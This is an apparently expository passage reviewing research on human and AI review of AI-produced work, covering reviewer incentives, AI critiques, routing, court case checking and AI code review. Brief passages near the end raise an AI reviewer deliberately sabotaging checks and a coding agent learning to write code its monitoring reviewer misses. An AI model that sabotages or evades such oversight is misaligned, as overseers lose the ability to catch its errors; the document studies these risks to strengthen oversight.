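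The experiments differ in too many ways to show why the teachers deferred and the programmers didn't. The teachers started with a finished verdict that they could leave in place, whereas the programmers had to work out what the code did before they could judge it. Programmers may also have more experience of AI mistakes in their own field. The code studies compared AI with a person or with no label, while the drop among managers came from comparing two descriptions of an AI. People may also look more carefully than usual when a researcher is tracking their eyes.

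The code studies show that an AI label doesn't automatically make people less attentive, but not that programmers catch more errors in AI-written work. An organisation should therefore test its own reviewers before assuming that they will check AI-written work less carefully.

### What it costs to keep people checking

Even a reviewer with no bias towards AI may reasonably decide to check its work less as it improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI system is rarely wrong, its overseers spend nearly all their effort confirming good work, and an employer has to pay them more and more to keep checking properly.

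*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a general version of the argument, in which the reviewer's detection rate depends on her effort. For example, a proper review might take effort the reviewer values at $3 and catch 60% of the AI's errors. The employer can see only whether the final result is right, and pays a bonus when it is. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, reviewing properly raises the chance of a bonus by six percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $50 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in one case in a hundred, the gain is only 0.6 points and the bonus has to be at least $500. The paper proves that when pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

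Reviewers have other motives, such as professional pride, but Bastani and Cachon doubt that professional norms are enough when the AI rarely fails.

According to Wharton, an organisation in this position might reasonably delay adopting a better system, prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or drop the human check and accept some failures. An AI system with predictable weaknesses is a better option, where one exists, because reviewers can concentrate on the cases where it tends to fail. An employer could also plant known errors and pay reviewers for finding them. Their reward would then depend on the number of planted errors, even if the AI rarely failed.

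Employers and staff can also disagree about how much checking is worthwhile. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a worker who can do a task by hand, pass on the AI's answer, or check that answer and redo the task if it looks wrong. The worker bears the effort, but the employer loses more when the result is wrong.

In their main numerical example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right alone and the AI gets 65% right. A right answer is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, and a wrong one costs them 6 and 12. Suppose that doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 in effort, of which the employer counts 30%. The two choices that involve no checking then compare as follows:

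| Choice | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Pass on the AI's answer unchecked | 3.1 | 4.9 |

A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's mistakes gains nothing by checking its answers, so they pass them on without reading them. The employer is then worse off than without the AI, even though the worker has judged the AI's accuracy correctly. Huang and colleagues also show that such changes can be abrupt. In their basic model, it is best to hand over either every task or none, so a slight difference in skill can move someone from doing all the work by hand to doing none of it.

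Workers who are better at spotting mistakes do check, but they check less as the AI improves because there are fewer mistakes to find. The final work therefore improves less than the AI does. With the detection curve in this example, halving the AI's error rate reduces undetected errors by only about 29%, as long as checking is still worthwhile.

### Telling the reviewer how often the AI is wrong

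A different assumption about how people find errors removes even that improvement. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that an error a reviewer hasn't yet found is equally likely to turn up in each further minute of looking. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find one, c the cost of an escaped error and R the cost of repairing one in time, both in minutes. The best amount of checking is then:

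checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Here q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. If it takes five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with one that escapes, q† is about 0.85%. A reviewer who follows the formula lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI gets 30% of them wrong or 3%. Her detection rate is 97% with the first AI and 72% with the second. The better AI saves her about 11.5 minutes a draft without improving the finished work.

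The example at the start of this section comes close to that pattern: 40 errors escaped before the tool and 38.5 after. If the reviewer has made good use of the time she saved, her lower detection rate may not be a failure. An organisation that wants fewer errors to escape would then do better to make checking quicker, for instance by putting the source document next to each figure. In Lijo's model that lowers q†, so fewer errors get through.

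All this depends on the reviewer knowing how often the AI is wrong. If she thinks it makes a tenth as many errors as it does, the model predicts she will check less and let through up to ten times as many errors.

Lijo tested part of this with an AI system as the reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the briefs and could look up each figure's source. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

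When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always checked either every figure or none. At a rate of 2%, about three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, just over half of reviews covered every figure, and at 10% and above, all of them did.

Lijo then used 40 briefs, 12 of which (30%) contained an error. The reviewing model corrected all 12 errors when told the true rate. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up on 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine errors. It could still recognise errors, since it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped, as it still missed seven errors. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

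The test covered only one model, which may just have been doing the arithmetic in its instructions, so it is weak evidence about human reviewers. It also can't show whether AI reviewers are subject to the prevalence effect, because none of the briefs at the 2% rate contained an error. But it suggests that anyone setting up an AI reviewer should be careful what they tell it about the drafter's reliability.

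Someone has to measure that reliability, and auditors are well placed to do it. Lijo calculates that after about 67 audited briefs in a row without a mistake, auditors could be 95% confident that the drafter's error rate is below 4.5%. Haiku made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so at these prices the organisation could have skipped the review. In a separate comparison on 20 sets of filings, having Haiku draft and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and no errors got through either way.

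## Giving the reviewer an AI critique

A reviewer with only a few minutes for each case may catch more errors if she knows where to look. An AI system can read the work first and write a critique, which is a list of possible flaws. The reviewer checks each one, looks for flaws that aren't on the list, and then judges the work as a whole. In a food benefit case, the list might include a weekly wage that the caseworker typed as $412 but that appears as $482 on the pay stub. The reviewer can check the stub in seconds.

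### When a critique should help

The method relies on a flaw being easier to check than to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption and gives the example of a software bug, which is easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out than to find. The assumption holds for the mistyped wage, but it fails for an entry such as "the household's circumstances seem inconsistent", because the reviewer would have to reread the whole file to check it.

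Reviewers also need to be able to dismiss false flags quickly. In the earlier example, where each flag took five minutes, ten false flags for every real one cancelled out the tool's benefit. A persuasive false flag can do more damage if it leads the reviewer to "correct" sound work.

And the reviewer has to keep looking for flaws that the critique doesn't mention. Suppose again that the AI can spot 40 of 100 errors, and that the reviewer, unaided, catches 60% of both those errors and the rest. If she accepts all 40 flags and searches for other errors as carefully as before, she catches 76. If she only works through the list, she catches 40, fewer than the 60 she would have caught without help. The critique stops helping if her detection rate for unlisted errors falls to a third, or to 40% if she also wrongly dismisses one real flag in ten.

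With a critic that spotted 80 of the 100 errors, the reviewer would catch more than she would alone, even if she stopped searching herself. But the errors that escaped would then be exactly the ones the AI can't detect.

### OpenAI's early experiments

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked paid raters to find flaws in short summaries of stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. Some raters also saw up to eight flaws suggested by a language model. In one set of summaries, the writer had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. With the model's suggestions, raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without them, and took only slightly longer.

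The writers of these misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from assisted raters and 73% of those from unassisted raters, so the AI critiques hardly changed the proportion of invalid criticisms. But assisted raters made more criticisms, both valid and invalid. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the acceptance rates imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to about 0.4.

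The task suited the method because the passages were long and the raters were told to read only as much as they needed, so a critique could stand in for reading they would otherwise have skipped. The experiments also suggested that the model could recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them. A reviewer can't check an unexplained warning, so a critique may convey less than the AI can detect.

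Two years later, another OpenAI team tried the idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise Python code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them, so that there would be known errors to find. The human reviewers were also contractors, from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

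CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did alone. In a separate test on bugs that earlier raters had noticed, contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked without one, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT reported far more invented bugs and trivial complaints than unassisted contractors did, and the assisted contractors fell in between. They mostly filtered the AI's comments, deleting them often and adding their own less often.

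McAleese and colleagues also found that longer critiques caught more bugs and contained more false flags. They could adjust the length, but didn't know which balance would be best for the people using the critiques. By the earlier arithmetic, the best balance depends on how long reviewers take to dismiss a false flag and how much harm a missed bug does.

In another test, the team ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and reviewed the answer, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of them. The difference overstates how much a critique helps a reviewer, because the model also selected the answers that were reviewed with critiques.

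Similar AI critics now comment on working teams' code and on referees' draft reports. Research on oversight has shifted to whether people still catch the AI's mistakes.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues found that the form of the help matters a great deal. Sending people the 280 of 1,918 sentences that the AI was least sure about raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. They then asked whether AI help would make people more accurate on those 280 sentences, where people already did better than the AI.

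Ten groups of raters each saw a different part of the AI's work, or none of it. Accuracy improved significantly only in the group that saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected as evidence, without its reasoning or verdict. Individual raters with this help were right on 73.3% of the sentences, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. They were more accurate than unaided raters where the AI's hidden verdict was correct (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no less accurate where it was wrong.

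Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better where the AI was right, at 84% to 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Another group, which saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, did about as well as the unaided group on both kinds of sentence, possibly because the raters ignored the arguments, which were very long.

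With routing and evidence together, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, with about 29% fewer errors than the AI alone. That figure uses majority votes, and some of the raters had practised in earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

By a later round, practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Routing still helped, but the evidence no longer did, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. A trial with novices could therefore make a tool look more useful than it would be to experienced staff.

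The study tested fact-checking reports, not lists of flaws, but it suggests that a critique should state specific discrepancies the reviewer can check, such as "Stub shows $482, form shows $412." If the critique gives only a verdict, such as "This case should fail," she may agree without checking.

### Sending each case to the better judge

Routing worked in that study because the AI was right much less often on the sentences it was unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on a wider range of work. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online answered them.

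On the 952 questions used to test routing, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance. Routing could help only a little because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence didn't identify those questions well, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The rules left at least 93% of questions to the model.

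Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. In "top-2 assistance", people saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting the model's correct answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point rise on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

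In "subtask delegation", the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered those on which its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined all the answers. This seemed to help with long documents (up 25 points) and facts that people could look up (up 10 points), though each figure rests on 30 questions at most. It didn't help with deception. For a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A critique could fail in the same way, by listing small flaws in a piece of work whose whole purpose is wrong. Neither kind of help, when combined with routing, beat the 0.4-point gain from routing alone.

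A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found that people could contribute more. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and attempts at sabotage. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The panels were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a router that always chose correctly between them would have scored 78.0%. But the team chose tasks on which models did poorly, so people would probably have less to add in everyday work.

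None of the routing methods achieved much of this potential. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two judges alone.

AI help also made people less accurate on the items that the AI got wrong when it worked alone, which is where people were most needed. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, with none marked as its top choice. This help lowered the panels' accuracy on those items from 36.7% to 20.6%. A version of subtask delegation that used Google's Gemini led to a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy barely changed in either case because people did better on the items that the AI got right, so an evaluation that reported only overall accuracy would have missed the drop.

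Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop. Both assistants also lacked web search, while the comparison models could use it on two of the eight sets of tasks. But as in the two earlier studies, people follow the AI both when it is right and when it is wrong.

### When the reviewer knows the AI is usually right

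*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, examines this tendency directly in two studies. In the first, 192 people answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They first answered alone, then questioned a chatbot they knew was right most of the time. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's answer was right on three of the four.

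People were right 55% of the time before the conversation, little better than guessing, and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the chatbot's original answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both options. The arguments made this half more accurate on questions the chatbot got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

In 72 conversations, the person reached the right answer even though the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the chatbot gave the correct answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a system whose mistakes are consistent or one that deliberately deceives.

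The second study gave people much more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research on each. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right three times in four. Half also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Experts had confirmed that at least one point on the list was likely to lead towards the truth when GPT-4 was wrong. People were right on 73% of questions with the list and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

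In a more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the data and suggests that people may simply have answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. This strategy helps only as long as people know things that the AI doesn't.

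### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

AI help has worked better on a task with a fixed checklist and all the evidence on file. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule against them by default. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews up to 30,000 requests for these default judgments a year, and its attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases that the court had approved. The audit found that 4% should have been rejected outright, 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% needed amending before approval.

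The team built an assistant that marks whether a case meets each requirement and links to the passage or table it relied on. They trained 66 law students to review cases and randomly gave half the assistant. Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 25.9% less time on each. The gains were clearest on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. Once the assistant had found the page, the student could check the date quickly.

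Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply the following totals, adding up all seven requirements in the 204 reviews that each group completed:

| | Defects caught, out of 89 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Students without the assistant | 67 | about 145 |
| Students with the assistant | 75 | about 77 |

The court might benefit differently, because its staff appear to be too lenient, whereas the students without the assistant were too suspicious. The court had approved all 92 requests in a sample, including six that it should have rejected. Reviewers who hardly ever raise false alarms would gain little from raising fewer, so the tool's value there depends on whether it gets them to catch more defects. The students also had up to ten minutes a case and worked from an explicit checklist, which the court doesn't normally use. The team is planning a year-long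 study at the court.

This assistant did show its verdicts, and students sometimes followed wrong ones, but they caught most of its mistakes. This may be because Worledge and colleagues designed the links to make checking easy. The checklist probably helped too, because each student had to judge every requirement, including those the assistant hadn't flagged. The experiment didn't test the links and the checklist separately.

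### What does the person add?

In the court study, the assistant alone would have been right on about 93% of requirements, and the students who used it were right on about 94%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In several of the other experiments, the AI alone did at least as well as the people it was helping. *Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. These results raise the question of why a person should have the final say if the AI is the better judge.

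A person who can overrule the AI will correct some of its errors and overturn some of its correct verdicts. The results from Shi and colleagues show both effects, as a percentage of all items:

| Who gives the final verdict | AI errors corrected | Correct AI verdicts overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| People without help | 12.7% | 15.5% | 62.5% |
| People shown Sonnet's three candidates | 7.1% | 10.7% | 61.7% |

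On these tasks, letting people make the final decision on every item made the results slightly worse, with or without AI help. People with AI help overturned fewer correct verdicts, but they also corrected fewer errors.

One reply is that people should decide only the cases they judge better than the AI does. This worked for DeepMind's fact-checking, but the two later studies had no reliable way to pick out those cases. An organisation can't assume that its AI's confidence will identify them until it has tested this on its own work.

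A stronger argument is that people make different mistakes from AI models. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between people's errors and an AI model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. So if one AI has done the work, a person may catch errors that a second AI would miss. But this is an argument for an independent reviewer, and AI help seems to make reviewers less independent. Having the reviewer record her verdict before she sees the critique might preserve some independence, though people in the first *Confirmation bias* study did this and still ended up scoring below the chatbot. They knew little about the subjects, however, and an experienced reviewer would have more reason to stick to her first view.

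Jain and colleagues add that an AI reviewer might one day sabotage the checking on purpose. Its accuracy on past tests would then be a poor reason to trust it, and a less accurate human could still be useful, but only if they could spot the sabotage. When Shi and colleagues asked people to judge detailed plans by AI agents, those without help recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans. Those given one of two kinds of AI help recognised 81.2% and 84.9%.

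Jain and colleagues argue that AI can't entirely replace human judgment on questions about what people want, because human judgment defines the right answer. Even if an AI were good enough to replace a panel of people by predicting its decisions, someone would still have to compare the predictions with the decisions of real panels, at least for a sample of cases. That is an auditor's job, and it doesn't require a person to review every case. Jain and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to a mistyped wage, which is wrong whatever anyone prefers.

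The law may also require a person to decide, as in court, but this doesn't ensure that their review catches any errors.

If catching errors is the only aim, human review of every case is hard to justify once the AI is more accurate than the reviewers and there are good grounds to trust it. An organisation can test whether it has reached that point by giving its reviewers a batch of cases with known answers, along with the AI's critiques. If the reviewers overturn more of the AI's correct verdicts than they fix wrong ones, their time would be better spent on the kinds of case where the AI does badly, or on auditing a sample of its decisions.

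## Code review: help for the author or for the reviewer

A software team can give an AI critique to the programmer who wrote a change or to the colleague who must approve it, and a few experiments show what difference the choice makes.

### The path of a code change

A programmer who wants to change a shared program edits a copy, tests it and submits the edits as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge them into the main code. Automated tools check that the program still builds, passes its tests and follows the team's style rules. A colleague then reads the changed lines and comments on anything that looks wrong. The author revises the code, sometimes more than once, until the reviewer approves it. Bugs that get through are found later, often when a user reports a fault, and someone has to submit another pull request to fix them.

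AI can help at three points in the code review process. Before submitting, the author can have an AI tool look for bugs. Once the pull request is open, the tool can post comments on it for the human reviewer. When the reviewer has asked for a change, the tool can draft the fix.

### Meta's trials of suggested fixes

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials in which Meta tested AI-drafted fixes on its own engineers. The tool read a reviewer's comment and drafted code to address it, which the author could apply. It generally showed only fixes that built and passed automated checks.

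In the first trial, in late 2024, some reviews included fixes drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4o and others did not. Both the author and the reviewer saw the fixes. Changes with the fixes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. The 6.7% figure comes from the paper's results table, but the paper's text gives 5.5% for both. Meta withdrew the tool and asked engineers what had happened.

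Reviewers said they felt they had to check every AI fix before accepting a change. That is understandable, since each fix appeared directly under the reviewer's own comment, and reviewers are supposed to vouch for what they approve. But authors applied only about one in five of the fixes they were offered, so most of the fixes reviewers checked never went into the code.

For the second trial, Meta collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen, but reviewers could still open them. Authors saw the fixes as before.

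| Change compared with no AI fixes | Reviewers saw the fixes | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time in review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Reviewers' viewing time | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Total time until the change was closed | +3.0% | +0.3% |

Only the 5.5% and 6.7% increases were statistically significant. Authors applied fixes for about 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, almost the same share as in the first trial. Hiding the fixes from reviewers therefore didn't discourage authors from using them.

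Maddila and colleagues conclude that fixing the code should be the author's job. They contrast this with a similar tool at Google, which shows each fix to the reviewer for approval before the author sees it. Google has reported how often people accept the fixes, but not how much reviewing time the fixes take.

The comparison between Meta's two designs is less certain than the table suggests. The trials ran one after the other, and the published p-values imply that the second trial could have missed an increase of up to about 5% in time in review. The tool also showed no sign of saving time overall, since changes took as long to close with it as without it.

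Most importantly, the trials measured time, not defects. If the reviewers in the first trial stopped some bad fixes, the extra minutes may have been worthwhile. Collapsing the fixes saves reviewers effort mainly because they can wait to see which ones the author uses and check those in the next version of the code.

### When reviewers start from an AI review

A smaller experiment, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), did count defects. Twenty-nine developers carried out 72 reviews of short Python and Java programs, each with one to seven planted flaws. They did a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), and a third starting from a "perfect" review that listed every planted flaw. They were told that an AI had written the perfect review.

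| Starting point | Planted flaws found in a typical review | Issues reported, on average | Minutes taken, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 7.7 | 42 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 11.8 | 56 |
| Perfect review | 100% | 9.6 | 57 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the additional issues ChatGPT had raised as less serious than the planted flaws. The differences in time were not statistically significant and did not suggest that starting from ChatGPT's review saved time.

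ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the planted flaws on average. If the developers given these reviews had kept all of those flaws and found half of the rest, they would have found about 71%. They found 50%, which suggests that they mostly stopped searching for themselves. Their comments also suggest this, since they covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers working from scratch, and were largely on the places ChatGPT had marked. But ChatGPT may also have found mainly the flaws that developers would have spotted anyway. With only 24 reviews in each group, we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

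Even the perfect review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A very good AI critic might help reviewers catch more issues without making them faster. But developers kept almost every issue from the perfect review and 89% of those from ChatGPT's review, so it's hard to know how closely they checked.

The programs were at most 528 lines long, most of the planted flaws made code harder to maintain rather than causing it to fail, and AI reviewers have improved greatly since GPT-4. Even with better AI, human reviewers may well still drift towards the lines it marks, since the tendency is theirs. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have finished their own review. They also point out that the author could use the tool instead, but they didn't test this.

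### A million pull requests

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026 to see what happened when projects adopted AI reviewers. Over that time the projects went from human review to comments by language models, and then to AI agents that can search the code and run tools.

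About a third of the projects hardly used AI reviewers until agents arrived and then adopted them quickly. Their review time fell from 10.4 days per thousand changed lines to 5.9. Among the 46% that adopted AI gradually, it fell from 8.5 days to 6.0. Review time did not change significantly in the remaining projects, which had relied heavily on language models from early on.

Days per thousand lines can overstate the speed-up, because it also falls when changes get bigger, and agents tended to review larger changes in both of the faster groups. But reviews that agents started were also less likely to take more than two days, so some of the speed-up is probably real. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, yet pull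 requests took longer to close.

Zhong and colleagues also report that quality did not improve. They measured quality by the absence of "review smells", which are warning signs in the process such as an oversized change or a missing description. They didn't count bugs. At least one smell appeared in 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI, depending on how people and AI worked together, compared with 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone. Most of the gap came from a smell called "review buddies", in which one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI tool set to review every pull request will trigger this smell automatically. This is a real weakness only if the tool keeps missing the same bugs and nobody else reviews the code.

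Some evidence suggests that people inspect changes less when agents take part in the review. Agents took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases when they started the review or when several of them took part. The agent posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer approved a bug fix without being able to reproduce the bug, because the change looked "very reasonable". The study is observational and can't show whether such approvals let more bugs through.

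### OpenAI's reviewer in daily use

OpenAI uses an AI reviewer to help both code authors and reviewers. It reads every internal pull request, and many engineers also run it on their own code before submitting, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Unlike earlier critics such as CriticGPT, it can explore the whole codebase and run code. In the paper's tests, this led it to catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms.

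The team chose to have it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. They judge a comment by its expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

An AI comment might have a 75% chance of being right, take ten minutes to check and waste another five if it's wrong. It is worth posting if the bug would waste more than 15 minutes. But checking can take far longer. In a talk with the same title as the article, Trębacz (2025) recalls dismissing comments on her own code and realising only after an hour of investigating that the AI was right. If every check took an hour, the bug would have to waste more than 80 minutes for the comment to be worth posting.

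The difficulty of checking a comment also depends on who checks it. Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers, hired to evaluate the tool, found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. That favours sending comments to the author first, although a reviewer who knows the codebase well would find them easier to check than an outside evaluator would.

Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues add that fewer merged changes need a bug fix later than before, but they give no figures, and other things may have changed at the same time. They also warn that teams could start treating a clean AI review as a guarantee. In her talk, Trębacz says people are already coming to rely on it.

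### What AI reviewers catch by themselves

Several benchmarks from October and November 2026 directly measure how many bugs AI reviewers miss, which a high rate of accepted comments doesn't show. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used old pull requests known to have introduced a bug, as did Yang and colleagues. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 code changes written by AI agents, all of which had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) used short programs, each with a written statement of what it should do.

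| Test | Material | Bugs or buggy code caught | Sound code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 open-source pull requests | About a third at best | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 open-source pull requests | 71.9% at best | Not measured |
| Shen and colleagues | 90 agent-written changes that passed ordinary tests | 22% to 55% | 6% to 20% |
| Farrag | Short programs | About 99% | 4% to 6% |

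Pereira and colleagues show why developers' opinions of a tool can mislead. Google's Gemini Code Assist made comments that were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Their best results came from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the best score rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, five months later. Those scores count a bug as caught if it appears among the reviewer's top five comments, even if the other four are wrong. Performance also fell by up to a quarter on a large company's private code, where confirming a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

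The gap between the last two rows of the table probably comes largely from how hard the bugs were to find. The six models in Farrag's study approved only about 1% of buggy programs, but those programs were short and complete. The faulty changes in the study by Shen and colleagues had already passed one set of tests, as have many bugs that reach reviewers in practice. Claude Opus 5.5 approved 45% of the faulty changes at its high effort setting and 67% at low effort. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved 78% at low effort.

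Some of those approvals may have been right. An AI coder judged that for 32 of the 55 faulty changes, the original request might not have called for the behaviour the stricter test checked. Two of the three researchers also work for a company whose software uses AI review as a gate. Still, an AI gate helps, according to their figures. If one in six incoming changes is faulty, 83% are sound without review, compared with 91% of those Opus approves at high effort.

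Farrag also had to correct his labels, removing supposedly sound programs that turned out to have real defects. Before the correction, the models seemed to reject 10.6% of sound programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain the problem and fix it. Afterwards, these rates were 3.7% and 5.9%. When the models rightly rejected a program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. So if ten of 100 submissions are buggy, asking for explanations and fixes adds about two false alarms and yields about nine working repairs. An author would probably welcome that, but a reviewer, as at Meta, also has to check each fix.

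### When an AI agent writes the code

If an AI agent is the author, checking its own work and reviewing the pull request can amount to the same model reading the same change, before or after submission. A second pass can still raise some new points, since reviews by the same model overlapped on 52.2% of their findings in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). But findings aren't necessarily real bugs, and both checks will miss errors that the model can't recognise.

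A team with two models of different ability can also choose which one writes. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7's review repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke five, which raised their pass rate to 89.7%. Claude's own programs reached 91.4% without any review, so having the stronger model write worked at least as well as having it review, and needed only one model. But neither model's review improved Claude's programs, so a team that has Claude write is left without a useful AI reviewer.

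OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shares an underlying model with the company's AI reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Codex could learn to write code the reviewer doesn't flag. To watch for this, they track how often the reviewer's comments lead to a change, which is 46% of the time on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% on those written by people. They take this to mean that the reviewer is still similarly effective, but the evidence is weak because a bug the model can't recognise produces no comment and so affects neither figure. They also tested the reviewer on known bugs, and it did better on human-written code than on Codex's. Those bugs came from comments that an earlier AI reviewer had made and people had confirmed, so this test, too, leaves out bugs that AI review missed.

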